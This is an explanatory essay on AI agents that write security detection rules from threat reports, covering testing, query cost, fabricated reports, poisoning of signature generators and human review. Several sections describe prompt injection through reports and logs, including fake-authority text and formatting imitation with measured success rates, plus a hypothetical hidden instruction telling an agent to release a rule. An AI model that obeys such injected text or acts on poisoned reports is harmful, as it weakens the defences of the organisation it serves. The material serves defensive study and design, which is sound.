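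Some rare uses matter more than an audit. Before changing a remote server's firewall, careful administrators schedule an `at` job that restores the old settings in ten minutes, in case the change locks them out. If they send that command over a remote connection, the server typically starts a new shell to run it, and the rule matches. Blocking the command would remove the safeguard just when they might need it.

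Testing on a full year of records would cover most of these cases, if the organisation keeps them that long. For the rest, the engineer has to ask the people who run the systems. Testing on past records also offers little protection if an attacker has designed a false threat report to get past the back-test.

### Variants of the attack

Participants in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops mostly failed to improve a rule once it had passed the tests they could see. Writing down other ways to carry out the attack gives the author something more to test against. The `at` rule does badly:

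| How the attacker schedules the job | Does the rule fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs the pipeline with `sh -c` | Yes | The shell's command line contains the pipe |
| Somebody types it into an open shell | No | No new shell starts |
| Two spaces between the pipe and `at` | No | The rule expects one space or none |
| The full path, `/usr/bin/at`, after the pipe | No | The text after the pipe starts with a slash |
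| `zsh` instead of `bash` | No | The rule lists only three shells |
| `at -f job.txt` | No | There is no pipe |

An attacker can easily add the extra space, and an author can easily miss it. Günal's broader rule would catch all six. An author who widened the `at` rule in the same way would have to back-test it again.

Such gaps are common in published rules. Rajendran's audit found logic that missed 80% of realistic variants of an attack. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) studied Sigma's rules for program launches on Windows and warned that evading them can create serious blind spots. It also describes AMIDES, a system that looks for possible attempts to evade a rule by comparing each new event with both the rules and a collection of known harmless events. AMIDES can process about 156,000 events a second and could help detect variants that nobody thought to test.

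Language models are well suited to listing variants of an attack because they can write the same command in many ways, but they may list variants the organisation will never face. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) describes ARMS, which rewrites one Sigma rule into several that cover related techniques. It leaves out techniques that do not apply to the organisation's systems and gives the model real commands from Atomic Red Team to work from. It produced between 168 and 179 new rules in each configuration, and all of them converted. Each new rule also needs testing, so a team with one good rule might do better to use the Atomic Red Team commands as test attacks against it.

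### The cost of the query

A correct rule can still fail because it is too slow. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes more than 338 million simulated attacks that Picus, a company that sells attack simulations, ran on its customers' systems in the first half of 2026. The systems scored 58% for logging the attacks but only 14% for raising alerts. Performance problems accounted for 49% of rule failures, up from 24% a year earlier, while missing logs accounted for 41%, down from 50%. This is a vendor's data about its own customers, but it suggests that many teams already run more queries than their systems can handle.

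The load depends on how often a rule runs and how much data it reads. If 1,000 rules each take ten seconds and run every five minutes, about 33 are running at any moment. Suppose an organisation collects two terabytes of telemetry a day and its SIEM charges $5 for each terabyte a query reads. A rule that searches the past 24 hours every five minutes would read 576 terabytes and cost $2,880 a day. If it ran once an hour and searched only the past hour, it would cost $10. (The prices are invented, but the ratio is not.)

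With the less frequent schedule, an alert can arrive almost an hour late, and a record that reaches the SIEM ten minutes late can be missed by every search. Engineers usually make each search overlap the previous one to catch late records. The `at` query takes fairly little compute because it narrows the records to three shells before searching the command text.

A draft rule's running time during the back-test is a good first estimate of the load it will put on the SIEM, but the SIEM may be much busier on a weekday morning or during an attack.

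### When one agent writes the rule and the test

An agent can carry out all six tests by itself, but then one misunderstanding can spoil the rule and the tests together. Take the mistake in Claude's `at` rule, which looked for the pipe in the command line of `at`. An agent with that belief might write this event to test the rule:

```json
{"Image": "/usr/bin/at", "CommandLine": "echo hello | at now + 1 minute"}
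```

The rule matches, the test passes, and a model judge with the same belief approves the result. But a Linux machine would record something like this:

```json
{"Image": "/usr/bin/dash", "CommandLine": "sh -c echo hello | at now + 1 minute"}
{"Image": "/usr/bin/at", "CommandLine": "at now + 1 minute"}
```

The rule matches neither event. The test only confirmed that the agent agreed with itself.

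Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in ordinary programming. They had five models write short Python programs, kept faulty ones, and asked the same models to write tests. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. When the models saw only the task description, their tests found 25% of the faults. When they wrote the tests after the faulty program, in the same conversation, their tests found about 14%.

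Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it had to check its work, but still found fewer faults than when it worked from the description alone. Most of the five models were small or cheap, and the tasks did not involve detection rules, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the likely cause is that a model treats what it has already written as correct, and this applies just as well to detection rules. Even the independent tests in the study missed three-quarters of the faults, so separation alone is not enough.

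Systems that automate the whole process are especially prone to this problem. The agents in *FORGE* (2026), a research system, build a vulnerable application, attack it and write Sigma and Snort rules from the recorded traces. A language model makes most of the judgments about how far each attack got. Because the traces come from software that really ran, they avoid the invented event described above. But the rules may fit how these agents attack an application they built themselves and miss what a human intruder would do.

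*Turning an Attacker's Toolkit on Our Own Detections*, another vendor's account, describes an unrelated system of the same name from Mitiga, a cloud security company. The system plans and drafts rules, removes duplicates, and passes the drafts to a separate reviewer that looks for faults, instead of letting one model check its own work. A further stage attacks the surviving rules, and another runs them on real customer data to test whether they could ever fire there. People remain involved. Mitiga advertises that it keeps more than 1,000 days of telemetry, long enough to include a yearly audit.

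A separate reviewer is better at catching mistakes from the first agent's reasoning than mistakes both models learned from the same public rules. Testing the rule on the customer data is a better safeguard because no model wrote the data.

Shoaib and colleagues went further in separating the rule from its test when they evaluated Encore on 45 known software flaws. For each flaw, Encore wrote its rules from one person's exploit code, and the researchers tested them on logs of an attack that used someone else's. For 33 of the flaws, the logs came from Splunk's public collection, and the researchers never saw the code behind the attacks. Encore's rules detected 43 of the 45 attacks.

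For 31 of those 43, however, the rules only detected a request to the vulnerable part of the application, which harmless visitors can also make. On three of the applications, these broader rules flagged 27 of 736 harmless requests, the same ones that Splunk's own rules flagged. The absence of false alarms on 27,081 requests applies only to the narrower rules, which covered 12 flaws. Without independent attacks and a separate set of harmless requests, it would have been easy to report the 43 detections and the absence of false alarms as if the same rules had achieved both.

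A small team can get much of this independence with little effort. It can choose the test attack from Atomic Red Team or another outside source before the agent starts drafting. A real machine should produce the logs, and the SIEM's query engine should decide whether the rule matched, since that is a factual question that doesn't need a model to judge it. The agent can still help by proposing variants and explaining failures. Models have probably seen Atomic Red Team's commands in training and may write rules that fit them too closely. Changing details of the command before running it, such as its spacing or the path to `at`, is a simple way to check for this.

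## Fabricated threat reports that corrupt the rules

A rule can pass all of these tests even if the attack it detects never happened, because none of them checks whether the source report is true. The agent runs the report's commands on a test machine, sees the rule fire and finds no matches in a month of past records. Anyone can publish a blog post that looks like a threat report, and an agent that collects reports automatically may turn it into a rule before a person has read it.

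Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues assume that every report AutoSigma reads is authentic and unmanipulated, and that the public databases it consults are correct. They state these assumptions openly, and the simplification is reasonable for a study of rule writing. But AutoSigma also accepts blog posts and informal notes, which anyone could write. Its model judge offers no protection against fabricated reports, because an accurate rule for an invented attack should score well.

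### Four aims

An attacker might publish a false report, or tamper with a true one, for four purposes:

| Aim | What the attacker publishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | Legitimate activity, described as a sign of attack | The rule raises alerts on ordinary work or blocks it |
| A rule that is too narrow | A real attack with an unnecessary detail added | The rule misses the attack when the detail changes |
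| Overload | Many plausible reports | Worthless rules use up analysts' time and SIEM capacity |
| Prompt injection | Text that the agent will take as an instruction | The agent does something its operators did not ask for |

False matches do the most harm in a blocking rule. If a fabricated report lists the address of a software update server as belonging to attackers, a rule that blocks the address will stop updates on every computer in the company, without the attacker needing access to its network.

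An attacker who plans to carry out an attack benefits if the rule for detecting it is too narrow. Suppose a report correctly describes how intruders schedule a job with `at`, but falsely adds that they always give the job's script a particular filename. If the agent makes the filename a condition of the rule, the intruders can avoid detection by choosing another name. Agents already make this mistake without false reports, as ADÉ did when it wrote the recipient's own address into its rule for hidden scripts. An attacker can also deny a real threat, which Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) call "negative" intelligence in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*. The attacker publishes a claim that a genuine vulnerability does not exist, so that a defensive system trusts the true reports less.

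An attacker can overload analysts without writing clever reports. At AutoSigma's rate with a hosted model, 20 fabricated reports would produce 440 to 500 rules. If each rule raised one false alert every two days, the analysts would have roughly 40 more hours of work a day between them. AutoSigma's lookups make this easier, since a single mention of a known hacking group can lead to rules for the group's past techniques.

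Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a model receives both its operator's instructions and the threat report as text. An injected instruction might tell a rule-writing agent to add an exclusion or skip a test. The damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only write drafts, the result is a bad draft. If it can also search the company's logs and contact outside websites, an attacker might get it to send log contents out of the company. If it can release rules, an attacker might get it to switch some of them off.

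### The allergy attack

These worries predate language models. In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread faster than people could write signatures, which are rules that match fixed pieces of traffic or files. Researchers therefore built systems that collected suspicious traffic, extracted the byte strings that recurred, and blocked later traffic containing them. Anyone on the internet could send these systems traffic, just as anyone can now publish a threat report.

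*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack on systems that generate signatures automatically. In an allergy attack, the attacker sends crafted traffic that leads the system to generate signatures matching normal traffic, which the network's defences then block. The main target was Autograph, which treats a computer as suspicious if it tries to reach too many addresses that do not answer. Autograph then stores what that computer sends, cuts it into blocks and makes signatures from the most common blocks. Chung and Mok got Autograph to classify two of their own machines as suspicious, then had the machines send pieces of an ordinary request for a university web page.

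Autograph had a list of blocks from normal traffic that it must never use as signatures. Chung and Mok added every block from the target request to this list, and the attack still worked. The list contained the blocks that Autograph produces when it cuts up a whole request. Pieces of the request that started and ended at different points produced blocks that overlapped two listed blocks but matched neither. In every setting where the pieces were long enough to form a block, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced a signature for the target. Many of those signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer.

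Chung and Mok ran Autograph on recorded traffic from their two machines, without the background noise of a real network. They expected more machines and more repetition to overcome the noise, but did not test this.

A stricter safeguard would run each new signature over a large sample of normal traffic, much as a back-test does today. Chung and Mok objected that this took too much memory and time, which is no longer a serious obstacle for most rules. Their other objection, that an attacker can target harmless activity that has not happened yet, still applies. News sites put the date in their page addresses and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins, so an attacker could predict an address and get it blocked before the page appeared. The signature would match nothing in the sample when it was checked. Chung and Mok called this a type II allergy attack and argued that it defeats any system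 that checks signatures only when it creates them, but they left the experiments for later.

They blamed the weakness mainly on choosing strings without working out what each one does in an attack. The one system they judged safe, Vigilante, ran the suspicious input in an isolated copy of the attacked program, recorded how the input took control, and then blocked only inputs that met the conditions for doing the same. A harmless request never takes control, so it could not lead to a filter.

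Replaying a reported attack gives a rule writer only part of this protection. The replay shows that a command runs and leaves certain traces, but if the attack consists of ordinary administrative commands, as the `at` attack does, it cannot show whether anybody uses them maliciously.

Even a system that reacts only to genuine attacks can be made to block harmless requests. After FLIPS caught an attack in progress, it made a signature by looking for the stored request that most resembled the attack. Chung and Mok described how an attacker could send a real attack containing a copy of a harmless request, so that FLIPS would block the harmless request from then on. The equivalent today is a report that describes a real attack accurately but adds one false indicator, so a reader who checks the main story will find it true.

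### Signatures that miss the attack

Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, published at the same 2006 conference, did the reverse and made signatures too narrow. Their target was Polygraph, which could build a signature from the strings that all samples of a worm have in common. Suppose the worm's author invents `α` unnecessary strings, and each copy of the worm includes each string with probability `p`. After Polygraph has seen `s` samples, about `α × p^s` of the strings will by chance have appeared in all of them, so the signature requires them. Later copies often lack at least one, and the signature misses this share of them:

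```
F = 1 − p^(α × p^s)
```

If every copy of an attack has a 99% chance of including each of 400 unnecessary strings, a signature built from 100 samples contains about 146 of the strings and misses about 77% of later copies. All 100 samples are genuine attacks with correct labels, so checking them more carefully would not help. In one scenario from Newsome and colleagues, a worm that Polygraph would have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines reached 33% of them.

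An agent that works from one report is at a disadvantage because every unnecessary detail appears in its only sample, but it may have the advantage of understanding which details the attack needs.

False samples can have the same effect. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope even if 80% of its suspicious traffic was harmless. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues and also from 2006, describes a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares long random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break in. Polygraph merged samples whose common strings were least likely to occur in normal traffic, so it paired each worm with its decoy instead of with another worm, and the essential bytes dropped out of the signature. With about 50% deliberate noise, Polygraph could no longer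 reliably produce useful signatures. A system's tolerance for accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with deliberate ones.

### A limit on learning from an attacker's samples

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that a better method of extracting patterns would not have solved the problem. Suppose the correct signature consists of `n` strings that must all be present. For each string, the attacker creates decoys, so the system has `r` candidates that look equally plausible, which makes `r^n` possible signatures. The attacker sends messages one at a time, and the system labels each one malicious or harmless before learning the right answer.

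In the worst case, each message splits the remaining possibilities in half and the system guesses wrong every time. Each mistake then eliminates only half of the possibilities, so the minimum number of mistakes the attacker can force is

```
log2(r^n) = n × log2(r)
```

With three strings and 16 candidates for each, there are 4,096 possible signatures, and the attacker can force 12 mistakes.

A system designed never to make one kind of mistake will make far more of the other. If the system in this example must never block harmless traffic, the attacker can make it miss `n × (r − 1)` attacks, or 45. If it must never miss an attack, the attacker can cause `r^n − 1` false alarms, or 4,095. The second number is larger because the system learns a lot from a malicious sample, which contains all the right strings, while a harmless sample may rule out only one combination.

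Venkataraman and colleagues also found that the limits weaken when the strings in the correct signature rarely appear together in normal traffic. This matches the common experience that unusual attacks are the easiest to write rules for.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to an agent that reads reports. It covers systems that see only which patterns occur in the samples. A model that knows how an attack works has an advantage if it uses that knowledge, because it can ignore a decoy that the attack doesn't need. But the proof also assumes that the system learns the truth after every mistake and that no sample has a false label, whereas an agent can be given false reports and isn't told which ones they are.

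### Crafted files sent to antivirus companies

By 2013, somebody was testing working products in this way. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes the tests that reached Microsoft, where the antivirus team, like its competitors, had automated much of its work. Its software collected suspicious files from customers and other companies, classified them and generated signatures.

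In March and April of that year, about 300 unusual files came in through VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many companies' products. They were harmless programs with fragments of existing antivirus signatures inserted. The sender used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Several companies began detecting the files and passed them on to others. Microsoft's automation misclassified them as disguised malware and produced a signature that matched clean code. A partner company also had a false positive, caused by a signature it had copied.

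About 2,000 junk files followed, starting in late April. They seemed designed to find weak signatures that would match unrelated files, and one almost caused another false positive. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, which gave companies a reason to detect them.

Batchelder and Jia thought the sender was learning how the automation worked. They feared that the next step would be a malicious file altered so that its signature also matched a program on a chosen victim's computers. A search of the previous three months found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. The incident is good evidence that someone probed automated signature generation and caused false positives, but weak evidence that anyone used it for a targeted attack.

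### Fake intelligence written by language models

False text has since become much easier to produce. In 2021, Ranade and others adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to write false threat descriptions intended to mislead defensive systems. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) ran a larger experiment with newer models. According to their paper, *False Alarms, Real Damage*, the 2021 study did not measure how closely its false descriptions resembled human writing.

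Shafee and colleagues took 11,074 security posts from Twitter and had GPT-4o rewrite each one so that it kept the style of a security notice but was no longer about security. For example, a text about a system upgrade could look like a vulnerability warning, with an identification number. Three analysts removed 1,340 texts that did not resemble security content. A classifier built to find security posts on Twitter labelled 97% of the remaining 9,734 as security content. GPT-4o, which had written the texts, did so for 75%, and GPT-5-mini for 68%. The results were similar for passages of up to 1,000 characters based on real threat reports.

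The 97% figure leaves out the texts that the analysts rejected, and counting those as failures lowers it to 85%. A more important limitation is that the classifiers only had to decide whether a text was about security, not whether it was true. A fabricated report of an attack on a real product is about security, so even a perfect classifier of this kind should accept it. The study shows that filters for relevance are easy to fool, but it doesn't measure how well a model can spot a false claim.

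It also shows how easily fakes could be produced in large numbers, since each one took a single request to a model. In another test, a model paraphrased each genuine post ten times, and the specialised classifier accepted 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases.

The fakes did lasting damage when Shafee and colleagues added them to the classifier's training data, as a company might if its analysts had approved them. The classifier's F1 score was 0.93 after the first round of retraining and stayed above 0.90 until the training data contained 4,500 fakes, but it fell to 0.57 after the seventh round. A company might therefore not notice anything wrong for a long time. An agent that uses its company's past rules as templates could go wrong in a similar way, because it could base new rules on one that came from a fabricated report.

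### Prompt injection through logs

The closest measurements of prompt injection come from logs rather than threat reports. An intruder can put text into a log by sending a web request, because the server records parts of the request as they arrive. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, injected text into log entries about attacks and had GPT-4o-mini classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of injected text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each combination.

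With no defence, the injections succeeded 26.6% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by type. Blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, while text posing as a message from the company's own security staff did so for 68% of entries. Text that imitated the formatting around the log data distorted 96% of summaries, usually by making the model leave out the attack or play it down. A check for explicit statements that an attack was harmless would have missed nearly all of these distorted summaries.

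The strongest defence marked the log data as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers. It cut the average to 11.8%, but the imitation formatting still distorted 38% of summaries. On classification, combining the two measures worked less well than marking the data alone. False claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time with both measures and 15% with marking alone. The model had already read the false claim before it chose an answer, so limiting its answers could not undo the claim's effect.

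Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a similar test on five small open models, which summarised logs that a search tool had retrieved. The attack aimed to get an attacker's contact address into the summary, and it succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%). When the model saw only ten log entries, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time. With 100 entries and a single poisoned one, it never succeeded, because the search tool did not retrieve the poisoned entry.

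The result for ten entries may apply better to rule writing, because an agent usually reads one report at a time rather than a hundred together. But neither study used a threat report or asked a model to write a rule. The models were also small or old, and a current one would probably resist more of these attempts. None of the models could use tools, so a successful injection could only produce a misleading answer. An agent with access to a SIEM could do more damage.

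### What nobody has shown

A limited search found no published experiment that follows a fabricated report through drafting, testing and release as a live rule. Each step has failed somewhere. Automated systems have generated signatures for harmless traffic, filters have accepted false text, and models have followed instructions hidden in logs. How often a fabricated report would get through all the steps is unknown, and a team with good tests may well stop most such reports.

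Confirmed cases are also scarce. Shafee and colleagues write that companies rarely disclose attempts to poison their threat intelligence. Their examples are mostly false claims of stolen data that news sites and intelligence feeds repeated before anyone checked them. In January 2024, someone claimed to have stolen the data of 50 million users of the car rental company Europcar, which denied the claim and said the data was fake. Such claims waste defenders' time, but they do not show that anyone tried to corrupt a detection rule.

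One explanation is that attackers have easier options, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, and so have little reason to spend weeks misleading a rule writer. Another is that defenders have not noticed, because a rule that has become too narrow produces no alert when it fails. The attack becomes more worthwhile as more companies let agents act on reports without review.

### Judging the source

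The simplest precaution is to accept reports only from a short list of publishers, much as mnemonic does, but early warnings often come from elsewhere. An earlier study cited by Shafee and colleagues found that security flaws appeared in Twitter posts up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database listed them.

Filtering reports by reputation score is a compromise, because it lets through some false reports and rejects some true ones. Khurana and colleagues trained a system to rate the credibility of security posts on Reddit, using clues such as the author's standing on the site and the reputation of any linked website. It was right 71.5% of the time. It accepted 26% of the posts that human reviewers had judged not credible and rejected 31% of the credible ones. If one post in 100 is false, a filter with these error rates would reduce the share of false posts to about one in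 260 and discard almost a third of the true ones. A current model could probably do better by reading the author's past work.

But an attacker can build up a good reputation or steal one. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Khurana and colleagues estimated the resulting stock market loss at $136.5 billion.

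Publishers can also sign their reports digitally, which proves who issued a report and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from impersonating a known company or changing an address in its report. It does not help if the attacker has stolen the company's signing key or if the company's researchers were mistaken. The antivirus companies had a related problem in 2013, when they could share files without any record of where the files came from. Batchelder and Jia reported a new requirement that companies attest to the source of each sample they share.

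### Corroboration and local evidence

A second source strengthens a claim only if it has its own evidence. The antivirus companies had copied one another's detections, so one person's uploads looked like agreement among experts. In response, Microsoft stopped giving credit for other companies' detections. Threat reports spread the same way. News sites summarise a report, blogs summarise the news sites, and a language model can write ten versions in a minute. An agent should trace each account to its origin, count only the separate origins, and give more weight to an account with its own malware sample or victim than to any number of summaries.

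Early signature systems had this problem too. Some compared suspicious traffic across several organisations before blocking it, but Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker could send the same traffic to all of them.

Checking a report against public databases takes little effort and catches careless fakes. An agent can look up whether a CVE number exists, whether the flaw affects the product in the report, and whether the dates fit. A careful attacker will get past this check by citing a real flaw in a real product. The check also rejects reports of new attacks, which no database lists yet, and a team most wants to act quickly on those reports.

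An outsider can fake a threat report more easily than the company's own telemetry. Before accepting a report's claim that an address belongs to attackers, the agent can look up which computers have contacted the address, for how long and with which programs. If 300 computers have contacted it every working day for two years through the payroll software, the report is probably wrong, but if it is right, the company has an emergency. A person should investigate in either case before a rule blocks the address.

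Finding no matches is weak evidence that a report is fabricated, because most true reports also describe attacks that have not reached the company. Outsiders can also plant matches in some logs, for example by sending strange requests to a public web server to make it look as if an invented campaign has arrived. As the type II attack showed, the harmless activity may begin only later, so the team has to keep checking a rule based on an outside report after releasing it.

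When a rule may be too narrow, the best defence is to rerun the attack without the suspicious detail. If the `at` job works just as well under another filename, the filename should not be a condition. Without that condition, the rule will match more activity, so it has to pass a new back-test.

### Limiting the damage

Some false reports will get through, so the harm they can do must also be limited. One safeguard is a protected list of software, addresses and accounts that no rule drawn from a report may block. Autograph's list failed because it compared pieces of text. A better version stores recorded examples of the protected activity, such as a software update or an administrator logging in remotely, and tests each new rule against them. The result then depends on what the rule matches, however it is written.

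A protected list needs upkeep, because it will not include a program that the company installed yesterday. If rules ignored everything on the list, an intruder could hide by imitating an entry, as with other exclusions. The list should therefore stop rules from blocking its entries but not from raising alerts about them.

Another safeguard is to separate reading from acting. *The blind sentinel* describes guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, in which one model reads untrusted text without access to tools and another controls the tools. In rule writing, the reading model could fill in a form with technique numbers, commands and indicators, and the sentence from the report that supports each entry. An ordinary program would reject anything that did not fit. The form would have no field for an instruction to skip the tests, but commands are a weak point because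 they are free text that has to reach the model drafting the rule. The agents that read and draft should also have no permission to release, change or disable a live rule. A person or a separate program should make that decision.

This separation protects against prompt injection but not against false facts, because a false address fits the form as well as a true one. If the team records the source of each condition, it can find and withdraw every rule based on a report that turns out to be fabricated. Limiting the number of drafts per source and checking for existing rules that cover the same behaviour make overload harder, though an attacker can respond by using more sources.

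### One fabricated report

Suppose a company's administrators use scheduled `at` jobs to undo firewall changes that lock them out of remote servers, and an attacker wants this safeguard to fail. The attacker invents a criminal gang and publishes a report claiming that the gang uses `at` to undo defenders' firewall changes. The report recommends blocking any shell that pipes an `iptables-restore` command into `at`. The `iptables-restore` program loads saved firewall settings.

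Much of the report is accurate. Attackers do use `at`, the technique has an ATT&CK number, and the command works. An agent drafts a rule with valid syntax and real fields, and the rule fires when the agent runs the command on a test machine. If the administrators scheduled such jobs on six random days in the past year, a 30-day back-test has about a 60% chance of missing all six.

If the report appeared on an unknown blog, a list of approved publishers would block it. So suppose the attacker got it published as a guest article on a respected site. The site's signature is valid, and its reputation score is high.

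The agent looks for corroboration and finds four more articles, but all of them link to the first, and none includes a malware sample or identifies a victim. ATT&CK lists the technique but has no entry for the gang. The agent should therefore treat all five articles as one source, which might justify an alert but not a block.

A search of a full year of logs finds the six earlier uses, all by known administrators during planned firewall changes. This is the clearest sign that the rule would block legitimate work. If the company kept only 90 days of logs, the search would have about an 18% chance of finding nothing.

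The protected list could still prevent the block, depending on how the company built it. A list of important program names would probably fail, because the rule blocks the shell that runs the command, and nobody would think to list `sh`. But a recorded example of an administrator scheduling a firewall restore would match the rule and prevent the block.

Suppose the article also contains hidden instructions for the agent to mark the rule as urgent and release it at once. The form the reading model fills in has no field for these instructions, and the agent has no permission to release anything. A person receives the draft with a note that the rule is based on one source and matches six planned changes.

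If that person accepts it anyway as an alert-only rule, it will fire about six times a year. At ten minutes an alert, the fabricated report will take up about an hour of an analyst's time each year.

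## Where people review the agent's work

In that example, a person sees the draft only after the agent has accepted a report, picked a behaviour, and written and tested a rule. People can also step in earlier to make some of these decisions, or let rules go live and only withdraw them afterwards if needed. Where they step in determines which mistakes they can catch and how many hours the work takes.

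### Five decisions a person can make

| What a person decides | Mistakes this can catch | Mistakes it lets through | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reports the agent reads | Fabricated or irrelevant reports | Everything the agent gets wrong afterwards | Minutes per report |
| Which behaviours to detect | Misread reports, duplicates, behaviour that is normal on this network | Faulty conditions and field names | Minutes per behaviour |
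| Whether each rule goes live | Faulty logic, careless exclusions | Faults the reviewer has no way to see | Perhaps 20 minutes per rule |
| Which kinds of rule may go live unread | Kinds of rule that could do serious damage | Faulty rules of an approved kind | One long discussion, then spot checks |
| Which live rules to withdraw | Rules that cause visible trouble | Rules that never fire, and any damage before withdrawal | Little until something breaks |

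Choosing which reports the agent uses takes a person little time per rule, because at AutoSigma's rate one decision covers more than 20 rules. It is also a good stage to stop a fabricated report, before anyone sees a plausible rule based on it. But a person who approves a true report has no influence on the rules the agent writes from it.

Reviewing the agent's choice of behaviours probably gives the most protection per minute of the reviewer's time. The reviewer reads a sentence such as "intruders pipe a command into `at`" and has to know whether the company's own administrators do the same, but doesn't need to know Sigma. mnemonic's agent already lists behaviours before it drafts anything, so a person could cross out entries on that list. In mnemonic's firewall example, a network engineer could say within a minute whether colleagues use the packet sniffer to investigate login problems.

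People can catch faulty logic before a rule goes live only if each rule needs their approval. Claude's Sigma rule for `at` searches the wrong command line, which a reviewer would see if they knew how Linux records a pipeline. Otherwise, they would probably approve the rule because it looks reasonable.

Security teams already approve some automatic responses as a class. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on AI investigators in SOCs, describes older platforms that run scenarios people have approved in advance, such as gathering related events or sending a suspicious file for analysis. A team could do the same for rules. For example, it could let alert-only rules go live without review if they look for a file hash from a named supplier, matched nothing in 90 days of records and expire after 30 days. A hash matches one file, so the worst likely result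 is a burst of alerts about a harmless file that the supplier listed by mistake. A program must be able to check the limits. "Low-risk rules" is not a usable class, because a person or model would have to judge the risk of each rule.

The power to withdraw a rule works well against noise, which the SOC notices. It does nothing about a rule that is too narrow.

### Designs in use

ADÉ, Sublime Security's agent, submits each finished rule to a reviewer. Bertiger and colleagues compare this to an engineer's pull request, a proposed change that a colleague has to approve before it enters the shared collection. The agent runs its own tests before submitting, so the reviewer reads the rule along with the test results.

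Sigma-Hunter leaves much more to the analyst. The model returns a draft rule with a short explanation, and lists the logs it probably needs and some likely false positives. The analyst then checks the draft against local telemetry and field names, runs it on historical data, adjusts the filters and submits it for ordinary code review. Davaslioglu and Kompella say this keeps people accountable while shortening the path from a threat description to a reviewable draft.

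Sigma-Hunter requires more work from the analyst per rule. But the analyst must run each rule before it can proceed, and so sees the matches first-hand, whereas a busy reviewer can approve one of ADÉ's rules by pressing a button.

Most research systems leave out human review. Di Filippo and colleagues looked at eleven papers on writing network rules with language models, and ten reported no way for a person to give feedback. Research prototypes often stop at the draft, so this doesn't mean that anyone intends to run the rules unread. But these papers provide no evidence on how long review takes or how many drafts people reject.

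Before designing their own system, Di Filippo and colleagues also asked three practitioners how they write rules. All three start by working out which parts of the network an attacker could reach and exactly what they want to detect. They also consider where the detection system sits on the network, and one stressed the direction of the traffic. A published threat report cannot contain that information. The practitioners saw automation as useful for rule skeletons, metadata and suggested headers, which would leave the hardest decisions to people.

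### How review works in the Sigma collection

Companies rarely publish how they review rules, but anyone can read the reviews of Sigma's public collection. Three consecutive entries from 2024 in ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / SigmaHQ/sigma issues and pull requests* give a fair picture of the process. In one, a user reports false positives from a rule about listing files with the `dir` command. In the other two, contributors propose adding a program path to a rule "to avoid FP" and creating a rule to detect attackers who bypass the second login step in Cisco Duo. Both proposals are labeled "2nd Review Needed".

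Virkud and colleagues found that reviewers evaluate rules informally, so this process depends heavily on users to report faults. The timing of changes fits this account. In Long and Evans's data, 54% of the Sigma rules whose logic ever changed had a change within their first 90 days, compared with 43% in Splunk's company-curated collection. The median time to the first change was 60 days for Sigma and 148 for Splunk. The difference may be partly an artefact, because a change is not always a correction and Splunk had developed some of its rules internally before publishing them. Still, many Sigma rules evidently pass review and then need work once people run them.

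Complaints are one-sided feedback, because users see false alarms but not missed attacks. The usual response is to add an exclusion, which then applies to everyone who downloads the collection. Dhananjeyan and U point out that an exclusion can be right for the company that complained but create a blind spot for companies that never used the excluded software. Virkud and colleagues report anecdotal evidence of a similar problem in rules from commercial vendors, where some community edits made the rule easier to evade.

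Agents will make this review harder if they produce many more proposals. Virkud and colleagues built a tool that finds duplicates among incoming rules, which should save reviewers some reading. GitHub, which hosts the Sigma collection, has similar worries about open-source projects in general. Its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes temporary limits on who can take part in a project and a planned option to delete spam pull requests. These measures reduce the number of proposals, but maintainers still have to judge the rest.

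A company reviewing its own agent's drafts can search the logs its rules will run on, which Sigma's maintainers cannot do for their users. A reviewer who only reads the text of a rule gives up this big advantage.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Antipov's article opens with the claim that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without a hint. The claim very probably comes from a Microsoft experiment reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), whose figures fit it.

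Bono gave 167 professional security analysts a queue of 25 emails each and asked them to decide whether each email was malicious. The emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without help. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent for each email and a short reason for it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, both with plausible reasons attached. (A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an agent was involved.)

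| Email and the agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent wrongly said harmless | 46% missed it | 17% missed it |
| Harmless, agent wrongly said malicious | 54% got it wrong | 48% got it wrong |
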